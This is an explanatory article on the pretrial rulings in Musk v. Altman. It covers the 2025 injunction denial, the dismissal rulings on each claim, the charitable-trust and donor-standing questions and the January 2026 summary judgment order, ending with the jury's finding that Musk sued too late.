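# The pretrial rulings in Musk v. OpenAI

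## The lawsuit and the decision to hold an early trial

*Musk v. Altman* is a civil lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of turning a charity he had helped fund into a business. Musk filed it on 5 August 2024 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, and the case went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. The complaint soon expanded to 26 claims. Only two remained just before trial in April 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge's pretrial rulings had ended or postponed most of the others. In the first of those rulings, in March 2025, she refused Musk an emergency order and offered him an early trial instead.

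### The parties and their history

OpenAI (2025) gave its version of the founding in its answer and counterclaims, filed in April 2025. The filing is partisan but quotes the founders' emails at length. In May 2015, Sam Altman proposed to Musk an "AI lab" that would build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. That December, Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever launched OpenAI, Inc. as a Delaware nonprofit, with Musk as co-chair of the board. Musk urged his co-founders to announce $1 billion in funding and promised to cover whatever other donors did not.

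OpenAI says Musk gave far less than that sum. Sources differ on the amount. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) lists "$44+ million" as undisputed. The judge's January 2026 order gives about $38 million, as does Particle.news' *Musk’s OpenAI Lawsuit Set for April 27 Jury Trial in Oakland*.

In 2017 the founders concluded that computing would cost billions of dollars a year and began discussing a for-profit company that could take investment. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control, and later proposed merging the lab into Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a new "capped-profit" arm. Its investors could earn returns up to a fixed limit, and any surplus would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control. Microsoft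 invested $1 billion the same year. OpenAI says Musk knew of the plan in advance, turned down an offer of equity and raised no objection.

Musk, by contrast, alleges in his complaint that Altman and Brockman won his donations by promising an organisation that would put people before profit, and then built a network of for-profit companies in which Altman and Microsoft held large stakes. By late 2024 OpenAI was also considering turning the capped-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI stressed that the nonprofit would continue to exist, but Musk called the plan the conversion of a charity.

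Musk had already sued once, in a San Francisco state court on 29 February 2024, and had withdrawn that case before filing what Local News Matters called a "souped-up version" in federal court. An amended complaint in November 2024 added two plaintiffs, Musk's AI company xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member. It also added as defendants Microsoft and two people with links to the Microsoft and OpenAI boards. California's attorney general was named as a defendant too, but only because he had not responded to efforts to bring him in as a plaintiff. Marc Toberoff argued for Musk in the early hearings, and Steven Molo led for him at trial.

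### What a plaintiff must show at each stage

A US civil case can end at several points before a jury hears it, and the plaintiff's burden differs at each of them.

| Stage | What the plaintiff needs | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary injunction: a court order that stops a party from doing something while the case is pending | Evidence that the plaintiff will probably win and will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that fairness and the public interest favour the order | 4 March 2025 |
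| Motion to dismiss: the defendant's request to end a claim at the outset | A claim that the law would recognise if every alleged fact were true | Partly 4 March 2025, mainly 1 May 2025 |
| Summary judgment: a ruling without trial, after the sides have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses | Enough evidence to leave an important fact in genuine dispute | January 2026 |
| Trial | Proof, normally that the claim is more likely true than not | April and May 2026 |

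Evidence that points both ways is usually too weak for the first of these stages but can be enough for the next two. In March 2025 the judge refused the injunction, calling it a "toss-up" whether Musk's emails with the other founders created a binding commitment. Two months later, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025) cited the same "toss-up" and let the fraud claim go forward. The judge had not changed her mind about the emails, but at that point Musk only had to allege the promises adequately.

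### A charitable trust, by example

Suppose a woman gives her town $1 million. If she attaches no terms, the town may spend the money as it likes. If she gives it to run a free clinic, and the town accepts it on that basis, the money is in a charitable trust. The town holds the money but must use it for the clinic, and may not put it into a hotel, even a profitable one. The woman is the settlor, the person who creates a trust by giving the property. She could instead make a conditional gift, with a written term that the town forfeits the money if the clinic closes. Gonzalez Rogers noted in March 2025 that California courts prefer to read a gift as a trust rather than as a conditional gift.

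Musk argued that he was the settlor of a charitable trust because he had given money to support a nonprofit AI lab. OpenAI replied, in effect, that he had only made a donation.

### The four requests of March 2025

At a three-hour hearing on 4 February 2025, the judge told Toberoff that she rarely granted preliminary injunctions and that his proposed wording "would effectively have me running the business". She was surprised that anyone would give $45 million without a written contract ("it's just a lot of money to do on a handshake"). But she promised that "something is going to trial in this case", as Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025) reported. A month later she refused all four orders Musk's side sought, for different reasons.

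In one request, Musk and xAI alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had told investors not to fund rival companies, a boycott that would violate the Sherman Act, the main US statute against agreements that restrain trade. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's part of the claim. She held that he lacked standing, the right to bring a particular claim, because he was not xAI and had shown no antitrust injury of his own. xAI's part remained, but the company had very little proof. It relied on three news articles, which are hearsay, and admitted that it could not produce a declaration from a single investor. It had no evidence of an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. Altman swore that OpenAI had only warned certain investors that they would lose access to its confidential information if they took active stakes in competitors. Irreparable harm was also hard to see, since xAI had raised over $11 billion,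 some of it from OpenAI's own investors.

The plaintiffs also asked the court to ban interlocking directorates, in which one person serves on the boards of two competing companies. Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director, had sat on OpenAI's board until March 2023, and Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft employee, had attended as a non-voting observer until July 2024. Both had left before the plaintiffs first raised the issue in November 2024. The plaintiffs invoked the rule that a defendant cannot defeat a lawsuit merely by stopping the conduct at issue. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim (Count XVI) because, she held, the rule protects claims that were live when filed, and this one never had been.

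The judge also dismissed, for lack of standing, the claim about self-dealing (Count XXIII), meaning transactions in which a director has a material financial interest. California's statute allows the attorney general to sue. If the attorney general joins the case, the corporation, a member acting in its name, a director, an officer, or a person the attorney general has authorised may also sue. Musk and Zilis were former members, and the attorney general had not answered their request for authority.

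Musk also asked the court to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit, based on his charitable trust claim. Gonzalez Rogers did not question his right to sue on this claim, but she found the emails he relied on "highly suggestive" and not enough. He had to rely on emails because no contract or gift document set out terms. In June 2015, for example, Altman described a nonprofit "for the good of the world" and Musk replied "Agree on all." Musk also received reassurances later, when he seemed upset, and the judge rejected OpenAI's argument that no evidence tied its requests for money to such commitments. But other evidence showed that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself.

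She then found that, if a trust existed, the rest of the injunction test favoured Musk. OpenAI's certificates of incorporation state that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person", so preventing a breach would serve the public. Altman and Brockman had disavowed any intent to enrich themselves through OpenAI, so she saw nothing unfair in briefly preventing a change to its corporate form. She also agreed that using the public's money, in the form of tax-deductible gifts, to fund a conversion does irreparable harm. But she remarked in a footnote that Musk had undermined his claim of irreparable harm when he and a group of investors offered to buy OpenAI's assets for about $97.4 billion on 10 February 2025.

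All this was not enough to win Musk an injunction, even though the federal appeals court for the western states allows a "sliding scale". Under that rule, a plaintiff who raises only serious questions about the merits can still get an injunction if the hardships tip sharply in the plaintiff's favor. Gonzalez Rogers quoted the rule, but she also wrote that the other factors were "derivative of, and dependent on" the existence of a trust. She seems to have reasoned that an even chance of a trust meant only an even chance that there was any breach to prevent.

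### A defeat for Musk, or a warning to OpenAI?

OpenAI took the order as a victory, calling it "a big step closer to putting this ridiculous lawsuit to rest" in a blog post quoted in eWeek's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI*. Fortune (2025), like much of the press, led with the denial.

Several lawyers saw the order as at least a partial win for Musk. Joe Grundfest, an emeritus professor at Stanford Law School, told Local News Matters that Musk had won something, since the court saw "potential merit" in his claim and wanted more evidence. Michael Dorff of UCLA called the order "a big win", arguing that a pending trial would itself impede the conversion. *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail* (Meyer, 2025) repeated his remark. Some commentators went further, arguing that the court would have granted an injunction if not for doubt about Musk's standing.

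Footnote 11 of the March 2025 order contradicts that last reading. OpenAI had challenged Musk's standing on the trust claim, but Gonzalez Rogers found it "sufficient as a settlor", citing the modern trend in the law on donors' suits, and denied the motion to dismiss on that point. She left open whether a trust existed at all. The two questions are related, because Musk cannot be the settlor of a trust that was never created, and this is presumably what Meyer meant in writing that Musk would lack standing if there was no trust. But Gonzalez Rogers denied the injunction because Musk had not proved that a trust existed.

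OpenAI's reading also has problems. The order dismissed two claims and Musk's personal share of a third, and it left OpenAI free to continue restructuring. But it did not end the lawsuit, because it let the central claim proceed and gave it priority for trial. Those who read the order as a warning can cite some strong language about private gain and public money, but nearly all of that language is conditional, and the judge italicized the conditions. She did not find that the conversion was unlawful, or even that it probably was. Grundfest's more modest reading fits the text best.

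Meyer also quoted a sceptic, Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School, who argued that a donor without a binding contract cannot control a nonprofit's choice to convert. That was a reasonable prediction about Musk's evidence, but it is too narrow as a description of the order, because Gonzalez Rogers treated a contract and a charitable trust as alternatives, and Musk needed only one.

### The early trial and its moving date

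The judge thought the full case would probably not be ready for trial until 2027 or 2028. Given the public interest in the conversion, she offered to try the conversion claim in the fall of 2025, possibly with the related contract claims, if the rest of the case waited. Ten days later the two sides jointly proposed a December 2025 trial and put off the question of whether a jury or the judge alone would decide it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI and Musk agree to fast tracked trial over for-profit shift*.

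At a hearing on 4 April 2025, Gonzalez Rogers set the trial for 16 March 2026 instead of the December date they had sought. Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Altman Fight Over OpenAI Overhaul Set for March Trial* (2025) reported the date that day, and Reuters' *Musk and OpenAI jury trial to begin in spring next year* (2025) confirmed that there would be a jury. She also stayed the antitrust claims indefinitely, according to *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft* (Atkins, 2025). This divided the case into phase-one claims, which would go to the early trial, and phase-two claims, which would wait.

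The parties submitted competing proposals for which claims belonged in phase one, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted OpenAI's, which covered far more than she had offered in March. Besides the trust and contract claims, phase one now included fraud, unjust enrichment, false advertising, breach of fiduciary duty and racketeering, so OpenAI could ask her to dismiss all of them in the spring of 2025 rather than years later.

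In April 2026, days before the trial, the judge split the trial itself into a stage on liability and, if necessary, a stage on remedies (Daily Journal, *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*). This split is easy to confuse with the earlier division of the claims into phases, but both of its stages concerned phase-one claims.

The trial date slipped twice more. By early January 2026 it was set for 30 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026). *Musk, OpenAI for-profit dispute gets late April date for California jury trial* (Swift, 2026) reported that within a week it had moved to 27 April, with about a month set aside. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) confirmed jury selection for that day and opening statements no earlier than the next. It gave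 Musk and the OpenAI defendants 24 hours each to present their cases on liability, and gave Microsoft eight hours. OpenAI had completed its restructuring in October 2025, six months before the jury sat, so the conversion that Musk had asked the judge to stop was already done.

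## Which claims survived the motions to dismiss

On 1 May 2025, Gonzalez Rogers ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss without holding a hearing. Of the fifteen phase-one claims then remaining, seven survived against at least one defendant. She dismissed the other eight but allowed Musk to rewrite three of them. Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* later said the defendants could not escape "the bulk" of the lawsuit. That slightly overstates the count, since just under half the claims survived, but those claims included the trust and fraud claims at the centre of the case.

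Musk's lawyers renumbered the claims three weeks later, so the same count number can refer to different claims. "Count XIX" was first a false advertising claim, which the judge dismissed, and then the main claim against Microsoft, which survived. The table therefore lists the claims by name.

| Claim | Defendants | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of express contract | Altman, OpenAI | Dismissed | Emails did not make a contract |
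| Breach of implied-in-fact contract | Altman, OpenAI | Survived | Musk alleged conduct that could show an agreement |
| Breach of the implied covenant of good faith | Altman, OpenAI | Dismissed, with leave to amend | It repeated the implied contract claim |
| Unjust enrichment | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI, Microsoft | Survived | It rested on other claims that survived |
| Interference with contract | For-profit subsidiaries, Microsoft | Survived against Microsoft only | An agent cannot interfere with its principal's contract |
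| Constructive fraud | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI | Survived | A contract or trust could create the necessary duty |
| Fraud | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI | Survived | Musk alleged specific promises made in bad faith |
| Aiding and abetting fraud | For-profit subsidiaries, Microsoft | Dismissed | The subsidiaries were agents; Microsoft's alleged help came too late |
| False advertising under California law | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI | Dismissed | Musk had not relied on the public statements |
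| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI | Survived | The judge had already refused to dismiss it in March |
| Aiding and abetting breach of fiduciary duty to Musk | For-profit subsidiaries, Microsoft | Survived against Microsoft only | Musk plausibly alleged that Microsoft knew of the trust and helped to breach it |
| Breach of fiduciary duty to OpenAI | Altman, Brockman | Dismissed | Former members cannot sue on OpenAI's behalf |
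| Aiding and abetting breach of fiduciary duty to OpenAI | For-profit subsidiaries, Microsoft | Dismissed | Former members cannot sue on OpenAI's behalf |
| Racketeering, and conspiracy to commit it (two claims) | Altman, Brockman, Microsoft, for-profit subsidiaries | Dismissed, with leave to amend | Musk and xAI identified no pattern of crimes |

### The emails, the conduct and the promises

A contract is express when the parties state its terms in words. Both sides agreed that no single document set out a deal, so Musk argued that emails he had exchanged with various defendants between 2015 and 2019 formed an express contract. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed and dismissed the claim without allowing him to amend it. She still left open whether any binding promises existed, as she had in March.

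An implied-in-fact contract is as binding as an express one, but it comes from what people do. Someone who gets a haircut at a barbershop owes the price even if nobody mentioned payment. Musk alleged that the defendants' conduct showed an agreement of this kind, that he had kept his side of it and that they had broken theirs. This claim survived even though his express contract claim, based on the same history, failed. The law lets a plaintiff plead alternatives, and a judge can read emails attached to a complaint and decide that they are not a contract, whereas a dispute over years of conduct usually has to wait for evidence.

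To plead fraud, Musk had to allege that the defendants made a promise they did not intend to keep, and that he reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. He did not need to allege a contract. According to his complaint, the defendants got his contributions by promising to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, while intending to use the money to start a business that would enrich them. The judge held that these promises were more than "puffery", or boasting too vague to support a lawsuit, and that Musk had described them in the detail that federal rules require for fraud claims. She declined to decide at this stage whether he had sued too late.

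Constructive fraud means misleading someone in breach of a duty of trust owed to them. In May the judge said this duty could come from a contract or a charitable trust. In her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2026), she described the claim as resting on the charitable trust.

Unjust enrichment, a claim that a defendant must give back a benefit it would be unfair to keep, depended on the other claims. Against OpenAI, it was based on the alleged implied contract and both kinds of fraud. Against Microsoft, it was based on interference with contract and aiding a breach of fiduciary duty, and it survived in May only because those two claims did.

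### Subsidiaries, co-authors and former members

Musk accused OpenAI's for-profit subsidiaries of interfering with his contract, aiding the fraud and aiding the breach of duty. Under California's "agent's immunity rule", agents acting for a principal cannot be liable for conspiring with that principal. Gonzalez Rogers applied the same reasoning to the interference and aiding-and-abetting claims. This was hard to avoid because the complaint alleged that Altman and Brockman's group had formed the companies to carry out the fraud and that the companies knew whatever their officers knew. Elsewhere in the complaint, Musk denied in a single sentence that any agency relationship existed, but the judge rejected this as "generalized, conclusory, and contradictory".

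The judge dismissed Musk's false advertising claim, which relied on a statement OpenAI published on its website on 11 December 2015, promising to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk's complaint said that he had agreed to fund the project in June 2015, six months before the statement appeared, and the exhibits showed that he had helped to write it. The law professor Tushnet (2025) called this part of the case "funny" in *court holds Elon Musk couldn't be deceived by statements he coauthored*. The title is a fair summary, though the dates alone would have been a problem for Musk. He would have needed to point to a public statement he had not helped to write. The judge also dismissed his share of a separate federal false advertising claim, which alleged harm to a competitor, because the competitor was xAI and not Musk. xAI's share went to phase two.

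Musk and Zilis had also tried to sue Altman and Brockman on OpenAI's behalf for breaching duties they owed to the organisation. The March ruling on self-dealing also barred these claims, because Musk and Zilis were no longer members of OpenAI.

The racketeering claims relied on RICO, a federal statute that Congress wrote with organised crime in mind. A defendant violates its main provision by running an enterprise through a "pattern" of listed crimes, which include some kinds of fraud. Musk and xAI alleged that OpenAI was the enterprise, and that the defendants had exploited Musk's donations, developed valuable technology and created a string of companies. Gonzalez Rogers found that developing technology and setting up subsidiaries are not listed crimes, and that the other allegations had no clear link to how the defendants ran OpenAI. Musk could still have been the victim of fraud, because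 a false promise to one donor can support a fraud claim even if the whole organisation did not operate through repeated crime.

Claims under two other RICO provisions, on investing racketeering money and on gaining control of an enterprise, failed for a different reason: these provisions require an injury separate from the one the crimes caused. The plaintiffs said that Musk had lost his $44 million and that xAI had suffered the separate injury, but they did not allege that Musk and xAI were legally the same. The judge also quoted OpenAI's objection that xAI, launched in 2023, could hardly explain how the alleged misuse of donations from 2018 had harmed it.

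### Why Microsoft escaped one aiding claim and not the other

Musk accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting both the fraud and the breach of fiduciary duty. The two claims concern different wrongs committed at different times.

Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim that Microsoft aided the alleged fraud because "later activity cannot give rise to liability for an earlier fraudulent promise". The allegedly false promises were made in emails from 2015 to early 2019. Microsoft did nothing that could plausibly count as helping OpenAI move to a for-profit structure until July 2019, when it made its first $1 billion investment. Musk also alleged that Microsoft had learned of the promises while investigating OpenAI before investing. Gonzalez Rogers found that insufficient, since a company can know that someone made a promise without knowing that it was a lie.

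The judge looked to when the defendants made the promises, and the complaint did not accuse Microsoft of helping them make any. It therefore did not matter that Musk, who kept paying for OpenAI's offices until September 2020, may still have been relying on the promises when Microsoft became involved.

The timing of events did not defeat the other claim against Microsoft, that it aided a breach of charitable trust. If OpenAI held Musk's gifts in a charitable trust, it could breach that trust each time it used the charity's assets for private profit, including after July 2019. The judge found it plausible that Microsoft knew of the trust and substantially helped OpenAI violate it. But she narrowed the claim by rejecting a second ground for liability under California law, which doesn't require the same proof of knowledge but applies only when the helper's own conduct breaches a duty to the victim.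 Microsoft owed Musk no duty. He therefore had to prove that Microsoft actually knew of the breach, which became the main dispute between them at summary judgment.

### The brief from former OpenAI employees

Former OpenAI employees asked to file an amicus brief, a submission from non-parties who want to help the court decide. In a footnote, Gonzalez Rogers refused because the brief contained "factual assertions" and did not help her with the legal questions. She already had to take Musk's factual allegations as true at that stage, so the employees could add little by confirming them, however credible they were. In the same footnote, she denied OpenAI's request that she consider documents from the state court litigation, which she did not find helpful either.

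### The second complaint and the 55 defences

Four days after the ruling, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control and that the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation. Musk's lawyers called this a "cosmetic restructuring", and he continued the suit. His *Second Amended Complaint* (Toberoff and Parkkinen, 2025), filed on 22 May, rewrote only the good faith and racketeering claims, as the judge had required. Zilis was no longer a plaintiff.

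The new complaint lists 21 counts, including some that the judge had already dismissed. The plaintiffs concede in a footnote that she had dismissed the express contract claim for good, but they kept it because deleting it would have meant rewriting the later claims that relied on its allegations. They also kept the claim about interlocking directorates that she had dismissed in March.

Musk could now demand documents related to the surviving claims. According to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in July to hand over records about the board's brief removal of Altman, finding them relevant to the trust and fraud claims. In September, OpenAI also lost its attempt to withhold key planning documents about its restructuring.

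OpenAI answered the new complaint with 55 affirmative defences, meaning reasons why a defendant should win even if the plaintiff's allegations are true. Musk's side asked the judge to strike all of them or, failing that, sixteen in particular. The US District Court for the Northern District of California issued its two-page *Order Granting in Part Motion to Strike* (2025) on 29 July. In it, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the parties had "repeatedly over-litigated this case". She called OpenAI's number of defences excessive, added that the plaintiffs "too over-reached", and struck sixteen. The order had little practical effect because OpenAI could still argue that Musk had sued too late, the defence on which it eventually won.

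### Racketeering again, and OpenAI's counterclaims

On 12 August the judge dismissed the rewritten claims, this time permanently. The racketeering claims again relied on messages the defendants had sent Musk in 2015 and 2017. She had already found those messages insufficient to show "the operation of OpenAI as a fraudulent enterprise", as MLex's *Microsoft, OpenAI win dismissal of claims in Musk's US case* (2025) quoted her. The plaintiffs also alleged other misrepresentations without enough detail. The good faith claim still duplicated the implied contract claim.

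In the same order, the judge let OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk proceed. OpenAI had accused him of a campaign to damage the company through press attacks, posts to his more than 200 million followers, a pretextual demand for corporate records, harassing lawsuits and a "sham bid" for its assets. The counterclaims were for unfair competition and interference with OpenAI's business prospects, though headlines called them "harassment" claims. They centred on Musk's $97.4 billion offer of February 2025. *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition* (Swift, 2025) reported that OpenAI regarded the offer as a tactic to inflate its valuation.

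California's litigation privilege generally shields what people say in connection with a lawsuit. It did not cover Musk's remarks to the media about the bid, because they were too far removed from arguing a case in court, according to Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025).

Musk had asked the judge to dismiss the counterclaims or delay them, according to The Star's *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025). The judge denied the motion, but Musk still got much of the delay he wanted. Later in August, a magistrate judge ruled that OpenAI would have to wait for further evidence about his takeover bid, and the counterclaims ended up in phase two, so they were not part of the 2026 trial.

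### Musk gives up the implied contract

Musk himself gave up the last remaining contract claim against OpenAI in October 2025. The May order had required him to choose "a quasi-contract or unjust enrichment claim, but not both" within thirty days after the exchange of evidence closed. The wording is puzzling because the same order treated those as two names for one claim. A later order required a further choice, and on 9 October Musk chose unjust enrichment over breach of the implied contract.

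Unjust enrichment is not a contract claim, though it is sometimes called "quasi-contract". A plaintiff suing for breach of contract must prove an agreement and normally recovers what he lost because of the breach. In quasi-contract, the law imposes a duty to return an unfair benefit, and recovery depends on what the defendant gained. That difference probably influenced the choice to claim unjust enrichment, since Musk had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars and the company was now worth hundreds of billions.

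The judge had dismissed the express contract claim in May and the good faith claim in August, so Musk's choice left him with no claim for breach of contract. When OpenAI (2025) moved for summary judgment on 17 October, it faced four claims: breach of charitable trust, constructive fraud, fraud and unjust enrichment. The claim that Microsoft had interfered with a contract formally remained, but it depended on the implied contract, and Musk's lawyers conceded at the January 2026 hearing that it had to be dropped too.

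The alleged agreement remained part of the case. In her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the judge described the unjust enrichment claim as based on an implied agreement that OpenAI had failed to honour. Musk could still try to prove an understanding with the founders, but only to show that it was unfair for OpenAI to keep what he had given.

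## Why summary judgment was mostly denied

OpenAI and Microsoft next moved for summary judgment, asking Gonzalez Rogers to rule for them without a trial (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI bid to block trial on Musk's fraud claims denied*). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) incorrectly described these motions as requests "to dismiss" Musk's claims. Musk now needed evidence, and the judge read the emails, private notes and sworn testimony in the light most favourable to him.

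At the hearing on 7 January, the judge said that a jury would have to decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would not become a for-profit, according to Bloomberg Law. Eight days later she issued her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. She denied OpenAI summary judgment on all four claims against it, but granted Microsoft summary judgment on two of the three claims it faced.

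### Whether a donor can enforce a charitable trust

OpenAI first argued that Musk had no right to bring the trust claim even if he was the settlor. The traditional rule leaves enforcement of charitable trusts to the attorney general, partly to protect charities from harassing lawsuits. Gonzalez Rogers had already ruled for Musk on this point in a footnote in March 2025, and OpenAI was in effect asking her to reconsider.

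Much of the dispute concerned two editions of the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of American trust law that the American Law Institute publishes and courts often follow. Under the second edition, from 1959, the attorney general, a co-trustee or someone with a "special interest" may sue to enforce a charitable trust, but the settlor (the person who created the trust) may not. The third edition, whose section on this point dates from 2012, also lets the settlor sue. Its drafters wanted to honour donors' reasonable expectations and strengthen enforcement.

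The leading California case is *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), in which three trustees of a college sued to stop an alleged breach of charitable trust. Traynor, writing for the state's supreme court, held that the attorney general was not the only person who could bring such a suit. OpenAI (2025) cited a passage limiting these suits to people with a definite interest in the property, such as a trustee, a beneficiary or someone to whom the property might return. Gonzalez Rogers cited a remark that donors who direct their gifts to certain charitable purposes also have an "interest". She acknowledged that this remark was dicta, meaning that the court did not need it to decide the case, since the plaintiffs in *Holt* were suing as trustees, not donors.

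Her other main authority was a 2005 appeal about a $1 million gift for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA. If UCLA broke the donor's conditions, the money was to go to another California medical school. The donor sued over UCLA's failure to appoint a qualified surgeon, and the court let the case proceed. OpenAI argued that this donor, unlike Musk, had kept a right to get the money back. Gonzalez Rogers replied that the money would have gone to a different school, not back to the donor.

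She was right about that, but *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* supports Musk less than her order suggests. According to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Donor Standing to Sue to Enforce Terms of Donation*, the court held that the agreement was a contract with a condition attached, not a charitable trust, and Musk had given up his own contract claim three months before the hearing. Vogel (2005) did write in that case that the choice between contract and trust "supposedly determines" whether a donor can sue, which suggests some doubt that it should. Gonzalez Rogers also quoted the court's statement that the attorney general's power does not shut out a donor who has created a trust, but that statement looks like a fallback, since the court had found a contract.

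Gonzalez Rogers then had to show that California follows the third edition. OpenAI argued that no California court had adopted that edition's rule on settlors, and that a federal judge must apply state law as it stands. She replied that *Holt* had made the second edition part of California law, that California courts now treat the third as its update, and that nobody had cited a case requiring them to adopt it "provision-by-provision". California judges do consult the newer edition, but the two editions contradict each other on settlors, and OpenAI had cited decisions that follow the older rule. In one of them, *Patton v. Sherwood* (2007), a California appeals court called it "well established" that a settlor cannot sue without a right to the property's return. A federal court in California quoted that line in 2016, four years after the third edition changed the rule. Gonzalez Rogers discussed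 neither decision. Her ruling is best read as a prediction of what California's supreme court would do, and an appeals court could reasonably predict otherwise.

The judge also found that Musk had a "special interest" of his own, because he kept a right to advise on his gifts and had some evidence that he attached conditions to them. She held that a California statute on charities' assets gave him standing as well. OpenAI, a Delaware corporation, objected that the statute covers only corporations formed in California. She was unpersuaded because OpenAI had its headquarters, main activities and charitable assets in California.

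Scholars disagree about whether donors should have this power. OpenAI cited the law professor Iris Goodwin, who wrote in 2005, seven years before the third edition's change, that nearly all modern American authorities deny it to donors who have not reserved a right to the gift's return. *A Charitable Catch-22*, a law journal article, treats the UCLA case as the apparent start of a move towards donors' suits in California. It explains that such a move might be welcome because the attorney general has too few resources to make enforcing gifts a priority. Others worry that minor donors would bring vexatious suits. Musk was not a minor donor, and the attorney general had by then refused him permission to sue on the state's behalf. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Geeta Kohli Tewari, the sceptic of March 2025, had compared donors like him to parents who cannot control a grown child's career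 choice.

### Donations through an intermediary

OpenAI next argued that Musk had not given it the money, because his roughly $38 million had come through other organisations. He first gave to YC.org, OpenAI's fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that accepts tax-deductible donations for a project still waiting for its own tax-exempt status. Later he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. The donor to such a fund takes a tax deduction immediately and later recommends which charities should get the money. The fund's sponsor legally owns the money and may ignore the recommendation, though no party could identify a time when a sponsor had ignored one of Musk's.

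OpenAI relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), a decision by the federal appeals court for the western states. Philip Pinkert had a donor-advised fund at Schwab Charitable and sued over what he considered excessive fees. The court held that he lacked standing under Article III of the Constitution, which requires a plaintiff in federal court to show a concrete injury. OpenAI argued that Musk, like Pinkert, had given up the money in exchange for a tax deduction and had no legal interest left to injure.

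Gonzalez Rogers thought this read the decision too broadly. Pinkert sued his own fund over its charges, while Musk sued the charity that had received the money. Pinkert had no right to advise on the part of his money that went to fees, but Musk had advised the funds to give to OpenAI, and they had done so. The trial judge in Pinkert's case had also distinguished the UCLA case, in which a donor restricted a gift and sued to enforce the restriction. Musk said he was doing the same. Gonzalez Rogers added that a ruling for OpenAI would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

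When she described OpenAI's argument, she credited the appeals court with a sentence saying that a donor lacks standing because he gave up title and control. Bloomberg Law's *Schwab Charitable Platform Beats Suit Over Donor Advised Funds* (2021) shows that the sentence came from the trial judge, Laurel Beeler. The slip is small, but the correct attribution would have helped Musk, because the appeals court ruled more narrowly. It held that Pinkert had no right to direct the money and had not alleged that Schwab ignored his advice. It did not decide whether he could have sued under California law. Pinkert's case also differed from Musk's because Musk accused OpenAI of misleading him. Bress, who would have gone further against donors, noted in a separate opinion that nobody had accused Schwab of misleading Pinkert into opening his account.

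The ruling for Musk was still novel. OpenAI said that no court had let a donor sue a charity over money that a donor-advised fund had passed on, and Gonzalez Rogers cited no such case. Woehrle (2022), in *The Door to the Courthouse Finally Closed Shut for DAF Donors?*, had asked whether the Pinkert decision ended these donors' suits. Gonzalez Rogers's answer was no, at least when the donor sues the final recipient.

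OpenAI argued that if the sponsors (Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org) owned the money when they passed it to OpenAI, they would be the settlors of any trust, and that Musk had no power to put restrictions on their grants. The judge replied that Musk had recommended the donations and the sponsors had carried them out. This explains why Musk would care how OpenAI used the money, but not how his conditions became attached to it, so it leaves OpenAI's argument largely unanswered.

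### General gifts and specific gifts

Under the third Restatement, a gift to a hospital for its general purposes is charitable but does not create a trust. A gift to support medical research does create one, because it has a specific purpose.

OpenAI argued that Musk's money was for general purposes. Its tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted donations, and Musk had access to them and did not object. OpenAI said the only restrictions his lawyers could name matched its own certificate of incorporation and charter, which apply to every gift it receives. Musk testified that he had attached terms requiring OpenAI to be open source and to remain a nonprofit.

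Gonzalez Rogers found a genuine dispute about whether Musk had attached terms to his donations. She also held that a donor's terms need not go beyond the charity's existing mission. For example, a gift to a research hospital for medical research creates a trust, even though the hospital already does medical research. She declined to rule on Musk's "novel, and unsupported" argument that founders are exempt from the rule about general gifts.

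The hospital comparison is not exact. A research hospital also treats patients, so a gift for research limits how the hospital can use the money. Requiring a nonprofit to remain a nonprofit adds very little restriction, and if that is enough to create a trust, almost any donor could claim one. Musk's open-source term is a more promising basis for a trust. OpenAI promised open source in its certificate only "when applicable", so a donor who insisted on it without that qualification was asking for more than OpenAI had promised the public. The jury did not settle these questions. It found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on whether OpenAI had strayed from its founding mission, as Murray and Andhov (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*.

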